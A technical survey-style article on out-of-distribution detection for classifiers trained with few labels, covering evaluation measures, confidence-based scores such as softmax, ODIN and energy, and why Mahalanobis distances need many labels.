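# Out-of-distribution detection when labelled data are scarce

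## The task, the data and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model has learned. A classifier with K classes assigns one of them to every input, including inputs that fit none. Inputs from the known classes are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called outliers, or OOD. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags outliers so that a person can take over or the system can decline to answer.

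Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used photographs of skin conditions that medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases. The rest were a long tail of rare conditions, some with a single case in the whole dataset. A classifier for the 26 common conditions will assign one of them even to a patient who has something else. Adding the rare conditions as classes would not solve this, because a single case is not enough to learn a class from, and because clinics will keep seeing conditions that no dataset contains.

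Labels can be scarce for the known classes too. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) built detectors for classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. For sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue, they had 832 training samples for 65 classes, or about 13 per class. They also collected 33 samples from patients with tumour types absent from the training data. A model already in clinical use had failed to classify these samples accurately.

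### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score and a threshold $t$. The score $S(x)$ is a number computed from the input $x$, and here a high score means that the input looks ID. The detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge t$ and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the score that has been the standard baseline since. The last step of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into K positive numbers that add up to 1, one per class, and the score is the largest of them. The negative of a distance to the known classes can also be used as a score, so that inputs far from those classes score low.

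The score only has to rank inputs, so a softmax probability can be useful even when it is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the largest softmax probability averaged 91%. Real digits still scored higher than noise in about 90% of pairings, and a detector can use that difference.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept this scheme in their detector, ODIN, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Their classifiers were trained on all 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Many of the field's methods were developed with similarly large labelled training sets.

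### The labelled set and the unlabelled pool

The low-label setting starts from far less. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, define a labelled set

$$D_l = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

in which every $x_i$ is ID and $y_i$ gives its class among the K known ones, and an unlabelled pool

$$D_u = \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{m}.$$

The pool contains unlabelled examples from both the K classes and other classes. The task is to decide whether an example in the pool, or a new test input, is ID. *Topological Structure Learning for Weakly-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition $n \ll m$.

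In *STEP*, Zhou and colleagues kept 250 labels on CIFAR-10, an average of 25 per class, and 400 on CIFAR-100, an average of four. They added all the other training images to the pool without their labels, along with nearly 10,000 images from an outlier dataset. The CIFAR-10 pool therefore has well over 200 images for each labelled one, and about five in six of them are ID. This proportion matters because Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that the pool holds abundant ID data, whereas He and colleagues leave the proportion open.

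This task combines semi-supervised learning with OOD detection. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, traditionally assuming that both come from the same classes. In 2018 Oliver and colleagues found that unknown classes in the unlabelled data could lower accuracy. In 2020 Guo and colleagues, and separately Yu and colleagues, published methods meant to protect the classifier from such data. Zhou and colleagues, including Guo, objected that this work protected accuracy on the known classes but ignored overconfidence on outliers at test time. In OOD detection, Yu and Aizawa had already trained on unlabelled data that mixed known classes with outliers in 2019, but they had plentiful labels. Zhou and colleagues combined such mixed data with scarce labels and called the task semi-supervised OOD detection. A year later He and colleagues called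 the same problem weakly supervised, since having labels for only a small part of the data is a recognised kind of weak supervision, as is having labels that are too coarse or wrong.

Related fields use almost the same data for different goals. According to *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026), open-set semi-supervised learning uses the mixed pool to improve both the classification of ID inputs and the detection of outliers, while open-world semi-supervised learning also tries to divide the outliers into new classes.

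A few labels can come with a mixed pool, but some methods need a clean one, containing only ID examples. Zhou and colleagues point out that this requirement is demanding because someone has to confirm that every example is ID; web pages gathered by keyword, for instance, always include irrelevant ones. In practice, pools tend to be unsorted. Roy and colleagues, for example, had 271,433 unlabelled skin images, mostly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, and no way of telling which showed one of their 26 conditions.

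A large pretrained model can replace the pool. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, already has usable features for many objects, and a few labelled images per class are enough to tune it to a particular task. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) starts from a CLIP model tuned this way and computes a score from its outputs.

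The data may also have no class labels at all. *CLASP* (2026) applies vision-language models to medical scans and calibrates the detector on unlabelled ID images, using 1,815 images for tissue slides and 848 brain volumes from healthy people for magnetic resonance imaging. These images have no class labels, but they are all known to be ID, which is the information missing in the mixed-pool setting.

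### Two meanings of "semi-supervised"

The term "semi-supervised" has another sense in anomaly detection, where it usually means training on normal data alone, often with no classes within that data. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) uses it as a synonym for one-class classification. Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024), in *FoMo-0D*, follow the same usage but concede that the term "may be a misnomer" to people from supervised learning, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls it "confusing terminology". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, put both meanings under one heading.

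A detector that is semi-supervised in the anomaly-detection sense may need thousands of examples confirmed to be normal. Shen and colleagues, for example, pre-trained their model on synthetic datasets that each supplied between 500 and 5,000. Good results under those conditions are little evidence of how well a detector would work with 25 labels per class and a contaminated pool.

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) gives a technical reason to separate anomaly detection from semi-supervised classification. Semi-supervised classifiers assume that similar points probably share a class, which is called the cluster assumption. This is reasonable for normal data but fails for anomalies, which have nothing in common except that they are not normal. A method that groups all outliers into one extra class therefore learns to recognise the outliers it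 was trained on and may miss others.

### Near and far, seen and unseen

The difficulty of detection depends on how the outliers differ from the training data, and they can differ in two ways. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) illustrates both with a classifier of dogs and cats. A picture of a fox is a semantic shift, because the fox belongs to a new class. A picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because it looks different but the right answer is still "dog". *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, uses this distinction to define near and far OOD data. Near OOD data differ from the ID data in semantics only, while far OOD data also have an obvious change of style or domain. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, the near outliers come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (both ordinary photographs),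 and the far ones include handwritten digits and house numbers.

In medicine the near case is usually the one that matters. Roy and colleagues count an unfamiliar skin disease as near and a blurred or non-skin photograph as far. Similarly, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) treats held-out disease classes from the same dataset as near and images from other datasets as far. *CLASP* defines near more loosely, since its near outliers among tissue slides also differ in how laboratories acquired the images. These differing definitions make it risky to compare "near" results across papers. It is also risky to assume that a ranking of methods on photographs will hold for medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and concluded that the best detectors on natural images are likely to be poor choices for medical ones.

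Image processing can change how far outliers lie from the training data. Liang and colleagues made two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one by cropping small patches from the pictures and one by shrinking the whole pictures. The patches lay farther from CIFAR-100 by a statistical measure of distance, probably because a patch shows texture without a whole scene. ODIN, applied to one network trained on CIFAR-100, wrongly accepted 17.3% of the patches and 44.3% of the shrunken pictures.

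A mixed pool adds another distinction. Seen outliers come from classes that are present in the pool, and unseen outliers from classes that are absent from it. The formal statement in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explicitly allows the outlier classes at test time to share nothing with those in the pool. (Zhou and colleagues, like *IOMatch* (2023), a method for open-set semi-supervised learning, use "seen classes" for the known classes, which is a different matter.)

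A method can detect outliers less well when it has not seen their classes in training. *ProSub* (2024) divides Tiny ImageNet into 70 known classes, 70 outlier classes in the pool and 60 that appear nowhere in training. Its own method separated unseen outliers less well than seen ones. Of the other methods it tested, OpenMatch did equally well on both, and SeFOSS did better on unseen outliers.

The main experiments in *STEP* are at the easy end of this scale, because the outlier images used for testing are also in the training pool. Zhou and colleagues also tested on "unknown" outliers, but in the example they describe, the pool held the shrunken version of Tiny ImageNet and the test used the patches. Both contain the same classes, so they differ mostly in how the images were processed. Roy and colleagues were stricter and used entirely different rare diseases for training, validation and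 testing. They note that this may understate real performance, since some of the rare diseases a clinic sees will have been in the model's training data.

### Measures

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, if 95% of inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 95% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half. A detector that scores inputs at random has an expected AUROC of 50%, and one that separates ID inputs from outliers perfectly has an AUROC of 100%.

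Ten invented scores show how it works.

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Outliers | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

The five ID inputs and five outliers form 25 pairs of one ID input and one outlier. The three highest ID scores are each higher than all five outlier scores, the ID score of 0.70 is higher than four of them, and the ID score of 0.40 is higher than two. The ID input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

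A working detector needs a threshold, however. At 0.70 it accepts four of the five ID inputs (80%) and one of the five outliers (20%). The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at that setting. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, which lowers the threshold to 0.40 and lets in three outliers, so FPR95 is 60%. If the lowest-scoring ID input had scored 0.65 instead of 0.40, AUROC would have risen by 8 points to 92%, and FPR95 would have fallen by 40 points to 20%. A few atypical ID inputs can therefore change FPR95 greatly. It is still closer to what an engineer needs, and Hodge and colleagues recommend stating safety requirements as a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector".

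Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. *CLASP* uses outliers, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the toy set, FPR95 would then be 40% instead of 60%.

Neither measure reflects how common outliers are. For example, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% might screen 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease outside the known classes. It would accept 760 of the 800 ID cases and 40 of the outliers, so one accepted case in 20 would be an outlier. If half the patients had such a disease, more than one accepted case in six would be an outlier, but both measures would be unchanged.

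The AUROC also ignores whether the classifier gets the known classes right. Papers often report closed-set accuracy next to it, meaning accuracy on ID inputs alone. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) argues that this pair can still mislead, because neither number measures the combined job of rejecting outliers and naming the class of everything else. One measure that does is balanced open-set accuracy. It treats all outliers as class K + 1 and averages the recall, the share of a class's examples that the model gets right, over all the classes:

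$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{c=1}^{K+1}\text{recall}_c.$$

With ten known classes, a model that rejects everything scores 1/11, or 9%, so the measure is good at exposing over-rejection, the mistake of treating many ID examples as outliers. The AUROC can miss this mistake entirely. If all ten toy scores are halved, the AUROC is still 84%, but a detector with its threshold fixed at 0.5 now rejects every input. The risk of over-rejection is greatest when labels are few. In the *IOMatch* comparison, the outlier detectors of competing methods rejected the vast majority of ID examples, and results were especially bad with four labels per class.

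Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. With 10 known classes, a model that classifies all ID inputs correctly but never rejects anything scores 10/11, or 91%, and with 100 known classes it scores 99%. When there are many classes, a high balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model detects outliers at all, unless recall on the outlier class is also reported.

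## Why classifier confidence fails when labels are few

The simplest detectors compute their score from the classifier's own outputs. They require no change to the classifier, so engineers can add them to almost any existing model. But they depend entirely on the quality of those outputs, which is often poor when the classifier was trained on a few hundred labels.

### Three scores from the same outputs

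Before the softmax, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. If $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$, the softmax with temperature $T$ gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

Ordinary classifiers use $T=1$, and the baseline score is the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k p_k(x;1).$$

Detecting outliers by a classifier's confidence assumes that the classifier is more certain about in-distribution (ID) inputs than about outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used this confidence score to find ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A low score can therefore mean either an outlier or a hard ID input.

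ODIN raises the temperature and also makes a small change to the input:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big),\qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x)=\max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T).$$

ODIN uses the gradient to find which way to change each pixel to raise the score, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Liang and colleagues observed that this can raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers. For one pair of datasets they used $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0012$.

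At such a temperature every probability is close to $1/K$, so the score says nothing useful about how likely the classifier is to be right. The ranking of inputs can still improve. For large $T$,

$$\max_k p_k(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{K-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j\big(f_{\max}(x)-f_j(x)\big)},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit. The ranking then depends on how far the largest logit lies above the others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as bringing the score back to the logits, and distinguishes it from calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make probabilities match actual accuracy. ODIN thus assumes that the largest logit stands out more for ID inputs, and that their scores respond more strongly to the small change in pixels. It also needs some outliers for tuning. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from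 each outlier dataset to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, skips the division in the softmax:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-E(x)=T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)/T}.$$

This is a smooth version of the largest logit. With $T=1$ it is related to the softmax score by

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=f_{\max}(x)-S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

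Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the information that could separate them from outliers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax score of 1.00 and a photographed house number 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six outlier datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose by only one point on average, to 91.9%, and fell on two of the datasets.

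Detection with the energy score relies on training having raised the score for ID inputs in general. Liu and colleagues argue that training does this because each labelled example pushes up the logit of its correct class. However, the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy score but not the loss, so the loss does not fix the logits' overall level. Whether unfamiliar ID inputs end up with higher energy scores than outliers has to be tested, and with 250 labelled images, training raises the correct class's logit directly for only a few inputs.

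### Equal confidence, different inputs

A hypothetical classifier of cats, dogs and horses shows how all three scores can fail. It is given an ID photograph of a dog in an unusual pose and an outlier photograph of a fox. The table compares versions of the classifier trained on many labels and on few. The lead is the largest logit minus the average of the other two. It determines ODIN's ranking at high temperature if the input is left unchanged.

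| Classifier | Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax score | Lead | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many labels | Dog | 1, 7, 0 | 0.997 | 6.5 | 7.00 |
| Many labels | Fox | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.75 | 2.18 |
| Few labels | Dog | 1, 2, 0 | 0.665 | 1.5 | 2.41 |
| Few labels | Fox | 2, 3, 1 | 0.665 | 1.5 | 3.41 |

Every score separates the dog from the fox when there are many labels, but with few labels their softmax scores are identical. No temperature can separate them, because each of the fox's logits is one higher than the dog's. ODIN's change to the pixels could still help, but only if the same poorly trained network happens to respond more strongly to the dog. The energy scores differ, but in the wrong direction, so the detector would reject the dog before the fox. If the fox's logits had been 0, 1 and −1, its energy score would have been 1.41 and the detector would have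 rejected the fox first.

The dog and the fox tie at 0.665 because of two separate failures. The classifier's confidence on the dog has dropped from 0.997 because it has seen too few dogs to recognise this one easily. Its confidence on the fox has risen from 0.506 because nothing in the few labelled examples marks the limits of the dog class. More labelled dogs in varied poses should help with the dog but may do little about the fox.

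Classifiers trained on small, noisy datasets often have low confidence on ID inputs. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each person to recognise movements, mostly imagined ones, from electrical signals at the scalp. They left one kind of movement out of training and used it as the outlier. Each classifier had roughly 90 to 340 training recordings per class. For many people, the classifier was more uncertain about known movements than about the unknown one. The median AUROC of the softmax score was about 55% on two datasets and 67% on the third, and the energy score did about as well.

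Classifiers can be highly confident on outliers even when labels are plentiful, as in the house number example. Liu and colleagues point out that a network's softmax confidence can become arbitrarily high for inputs far from its training data. A detector can both accept outliers and reject unfamiliar ID inputs, and moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of ID inputs, including the unfamiliar dogs, also accepts every fox that scores as high as those dogs.

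### ODIN with 250 and 400 labels

*STEP* measures the damage on real images, using 250 labels for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues used a DenseNet, a standard type of image network also used in the original ODIN experiments, but trained it differently. They trained it with SimCLR for 500 passes over the labelled set and the unlabelled pool together. SimCLR learns features without labels by pulling the features of two altered copies of an image together and pushing those of other images away. They then added a linear classifier on top of this network and applied ODIN to it.

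The four outlier sets are patches and shrunken pictures, one set of each from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene. The table compares the results with those Liang and colleagues obtained with a DenseNet and all 50,000 labels.

| Known classes | Outliers | ODIN, few labels: AUROC | ODIN, few labels: FPR95 | ODIN, all labels: AUROC | Softmax score, all labels: AUROC |
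|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, patches | 81.0 | 53.4 | 99.1 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 59.1 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, patches | 76.2 | 64.1 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunken | 69.1 | 76.9 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, patches | 61.7 | 84.2 | 97.1 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 54.5 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
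| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, patches | 47.0 | 93.5 | 96.8 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunken | 52.1 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 70.6 |

On CIFAR-100, with an average of four labels per class, ODIN is close to useless. Its AUROC of 47.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points, is compatible with random guessing, which would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of labels, which made it hard to train a classifier that provides accurate logits, since ODIN depends entirely on those logits.

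The comparison with the full-label results does not cleanly test that explanation. Liang and colleagues trained the whole network with labels and tuned ODIN on outliers from each test dataset, whereas Zhou and colleagues do not mark ODIN as using extra outliers for validation. But poor tuning cannot explain the whole gap, because the plain softmax score needs no tuning and, with all labels, still beats few-label ODIN by 14 to 37 points on every outlier set.

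The network's training data included the outlier images without labels, and Zhou and colleagues report that its features could separate them from ID images reasonably well. A lack of useful features is therefore also not a good explanation. Much of that information seems to be lost when the network converts features to logits, which is the step that depends on the labels.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

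If inaccurate logits are the problem, a more accurate classifier should be a better detector. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that when labels were plentiful, classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy were also better at recognising inputs from unknown classes. This held across several architectures and training losses. They then improved the accuracy of a simple detector that uses the largest logit as its score, and it matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

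Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between accuracy and detection under tighter control. They compared 56 models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet but in different ways. They ran 21 detectors on each model, using eight outlier datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy that the original training method reaches (rank correlation 0.38, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly). Above that point, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08). Some of the training methods that raise accuracy further, such as blending two images into one, narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for ID inputs and outliers overlap more.

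A few-label model is almost certainly on the rising part of this curve, far from the decline at the top. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained one type of classifier with all the CIFAR labels and again with a tenth of them. With fewer labels, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 72.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 38.1% on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues had far fewer labels than that.

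The rising part is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because most of the models there had all the ImageNet labels. They were less accurate because their developers had trained them to resist deliberately misleading images, and low accuracy from scarce labels may not have the same effect. Mulder and colleagues' brain-signal classifiers are closer to the few-label case. Their classification performance correlated positively with detection by the softmax score on all three datasets, at 0.58, 0.37 and 0.77. But good classification did not guarantee good detection, since on one dataset the average AUROC for telling the known movements apart was 96%, while the softmax score's median AUROC for detecting the unknown movement was 55%.

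Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, offer a simple explanation for the link. They split the AUROC into two parts, one for ID inputs that the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Across the classifiers tested, the softmax score had a median $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ of about 50%, so it typically separated the classifier's mistakes from outliers no better than chance. $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ hardly depended on the classifier's accuracy. A more accurate classifier gets a better overall AUROC partly because it makes fewer mistakes for the detector to confuse with outliers.

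Krumpl and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified inputs and 67.7% for misclassified ones. If both figures stayed constant, a fall in accuracy from 77% to 38%, like the one on CIFAR-100, would lower the overall AUROC from 85% to 76%. A score based on distances to the nearest training examples had a narrower gap, 89.1% against 84.0%, so it would lose only about two points.

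This explains only part of ODIN's poor result. Even if its $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ were 50% and its $\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}$ 90.7%, the classifier's accuracy would have to be about 22% to give the 59.1% in the CIFAR-10 results, which is not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The calculation is rough because it borrows a figure from other models and another score, but it suggests that scarce labels also make confidence less reliable on inputs that the classifier gets right.

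### Learning what is ID without class labels

Knowing that an image is ID requires less information than knowing its class. Bitterwolf and colleagues used this fact in an experiment where 10% of the CIFAR images had class labels, which is 500 per class on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100. The network received the other 90% marked only as ID. It also received outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs.

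They compared two ways to use these data. Outlier Exposure, an established method, trains a classifier on the labelled images and teaches it to give every class the same probability on the outliers. It cannot directly use unlabelled ID images. The alternative is a network with $K+1$ outputs. The first $K$ outputs form an ordinary classifier, which learns from the labelled images. The remaining output is a discriminator, which learns to separate all the ID images, labelled or not, from the outliers. The classifier and discriminator share every layer except the final layer, so training the discriminator on unlabelled images also changes the features that the classifier uses.

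The table gives the average FPR95 on outlier datasets not used in training. The combined score is the product of the discriminator's probability that an input is ID and the classifier's largest class probability.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 10% labels | CIFAR-10, all labels | CIFAR-100, 10% labels | CIFAR-100, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 86.4 | 15.2 | 80.4 | 35.0 |
| Classifier with shared features | 71.3 | 29.3 | 77.3 | 67.2 |
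| Discriminator | 28.4 | 19.6 | 54.9 | 31.9 |
| Combined score | 29.7 | 16.0 | 70.8 | 33.0 |

Outlier Exposure became much worse at detection when labels were few, even though it trained on just as many outliers. On CIFAR-10, it accepted no images of uniform random noise when trained with all the labels, but accepted every one when trained with a tenth of the labels. The discriminator's detection worsened much less. Sharing features also helped the classifier, which reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.7% on CIFAR-100, about 14 points above Outlier Exposure on both.

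Adding classifier confidence to the discriminator improved detection with all the CIFAR-10 labels, lowering FPR95 from 19.6% to 16.0%. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 labels, it made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 54.9% to 70.8%.

The conditions behind these results favoured the discriminator. It had ten times as many ID images as Outlier Exposure, and its unlabelled ones came from a clean pool. It also did poorly on near outliers, despite its better averages. It accepted 73% of CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, and 93% of CIFAR-10 images when the datasets were swapped, where the classifier's confidence alone did slightly better, at 88%. The results also depend on the choice of training outliers. The discriminator's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.5% when the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR itself was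 drawn.

### When labels are wrong

A common remedy for scarce labels is to have the model label the unlabelled images itself. The model predicts a class for each image and is then trained on this pseudo-label as if a person had supplied it. Many pseudo-labels are wrong, especially early in training, so it matters how wrong labels affect detectors.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. Mislabelling 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors by more than 5%, whether the errors came from human annotators or the researchers introduced them. The table gives each confidence score's best AUROC with any of their CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on human labelling errors.

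| Score | No wrong labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 |
| ODIN | 91.5 | 87.7 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 |

The first 9% of label errors cause much of the damage. ODIN's additions helped little. As the share of wrong labels grew, tuning increasingly set the change to the pixels to zero, and choosing the temperature using outliers made no practical difference. Wrong labels pulled the AUROC towards 50% even when the researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to recognise bird species or aircraft models.

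At a given error rate, labelling errors scattered at random over all images hurt out-of-distribution detection more than human annotators' errors, which cluster on ambiguous images and easily confused classes. Pseudo-label errors probably cluster in a similar way, so they could be less harmful than random ones.

In these experiments, every training image belonged to a known class, even when it was labelled with the wrong one. A mixed pool also contains outliers, which pseudo-labelling can assign to known classes. Training on those labels teaches the classifier to be confident about inputs it should reject.

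### When only some classes lack labels

Labels can also be plentiful for common classes, called the head, and scarce for rare ones, called the tail, as with skin conditions. Researchers imitate this with long-tailed versions of standard datasets. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* uses versions in which the number of training images per class falls from 5,000 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and from 500 to 5 on CIFAR-100.

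Outliers can resemble head or tail classes, and the classifier may mistake them for either. The method therefore sorts its training outliers into those that look like head classes, those that look like tail classes and those that look like neither. It then uses different losses to separate the first two groups from the matching ID classes. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC of 76.1%, about one point more than applying either loss to all classes. The FPR95 was still 62.9%, even with 300,000 training outliers.

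A milder imbalance made detection easier. When the largest class had 20 times as many images as the smallest, instead of 100 times, the AUROC rose to 78.7% and accuracy rose from 42.8% to 53.8%. The milder version also contains more training images, so better balance may not explain the whole improvement.

The test images are spread evenly over the classes, and a single AUROC does not show which classes' images the detector rejects. If confidence is lowest for the classes with the fewest training images, a single threshold will wrongly reject images from those classes most often. In a skin clinic, those classes would be the rarest conditions the classifier was trained to recognise.

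## Why distances to class centres fail when labels are few

A detector can ignore the logits and use the features, the numbers that a network computes just before them. If the network gives inputs of the same class similar features, an input whose features lie far from every class is probably an outlier. A few labelled examples are enough to find a rough centre for each class. But the most common distance-based score also depends on how the features vary around those centres, which takes many more labels to estimate.

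### The Mahalanobis score

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the standard calculation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the $d$ features of an input $x$, and let $n_c$ of the $n$ labelled examples belong to class $c$. The first step averages the features of each class to find its centre:

$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i).$$

The second step subtracts from each example the centre of its own class, then combines the deviations from all classes into one covariance matrix:

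$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

This $d\times d$ matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The third step inverts the matrix and uses it to measure the squared distance from a new input to every centre. The score is the negative of the smallest one:

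$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the known classes vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the centre along the first feature has a squared distance of $2^2/4=1$, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of $2^2/0.25=16$. This weighting can reveal outliers that Euclidean distance would miss, but it also makes the score sensitive to errors in the smallest variances.

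The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Both assumptions can fail even with plenty of labels. Müller and Hein found that in some networks trained on more than a million images, the length of the feature vector varied far more than a Gaussian model would allow. In one such network, the detector scored inputs with short feature vectors as ID whether or not they were. Dividing every feature vector by its length before the first step lowered the average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet models from 42.5% to 34.9%. The division has no parameters to estimate, so it needs no extra labels.

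The detector *MahaVar* (2026) also uses the distances to the other centres. An ID input should be close to one centre and far from the rest, so its distances should vary more across classes than an outlier's. *MahaVar* still computes these distances with one shared covariance matrix, so errors in that matrix affect its score too.

### Why 250 labels are too few

The deviations within a class add up to zero, so 25 labelled examples supply only 24 independent deviations, and ten such classes supply 240. The rank of $\hat\Sigma$, the number of independent directions in which it has any variation, is therefore at most $n-K$. With 250 labels in 10 classes and more than 240 features, the matrix has no inverse. Networks often have more features than that. A ResNet-18 has 512, and the language model RoBERTa has 768. Zhou and colleagues kept 400 labels for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which limits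 the rank to at most 300.

Software can use a pseudo-inverse in place of the covariance matrix's missing inverse, but this gives zero weight to every direction in which the estimated variance is zero. An outlier that differs from a class centre only in those directions is then at distance zero from that centre, so the detector scores it as a perfect example of the class.

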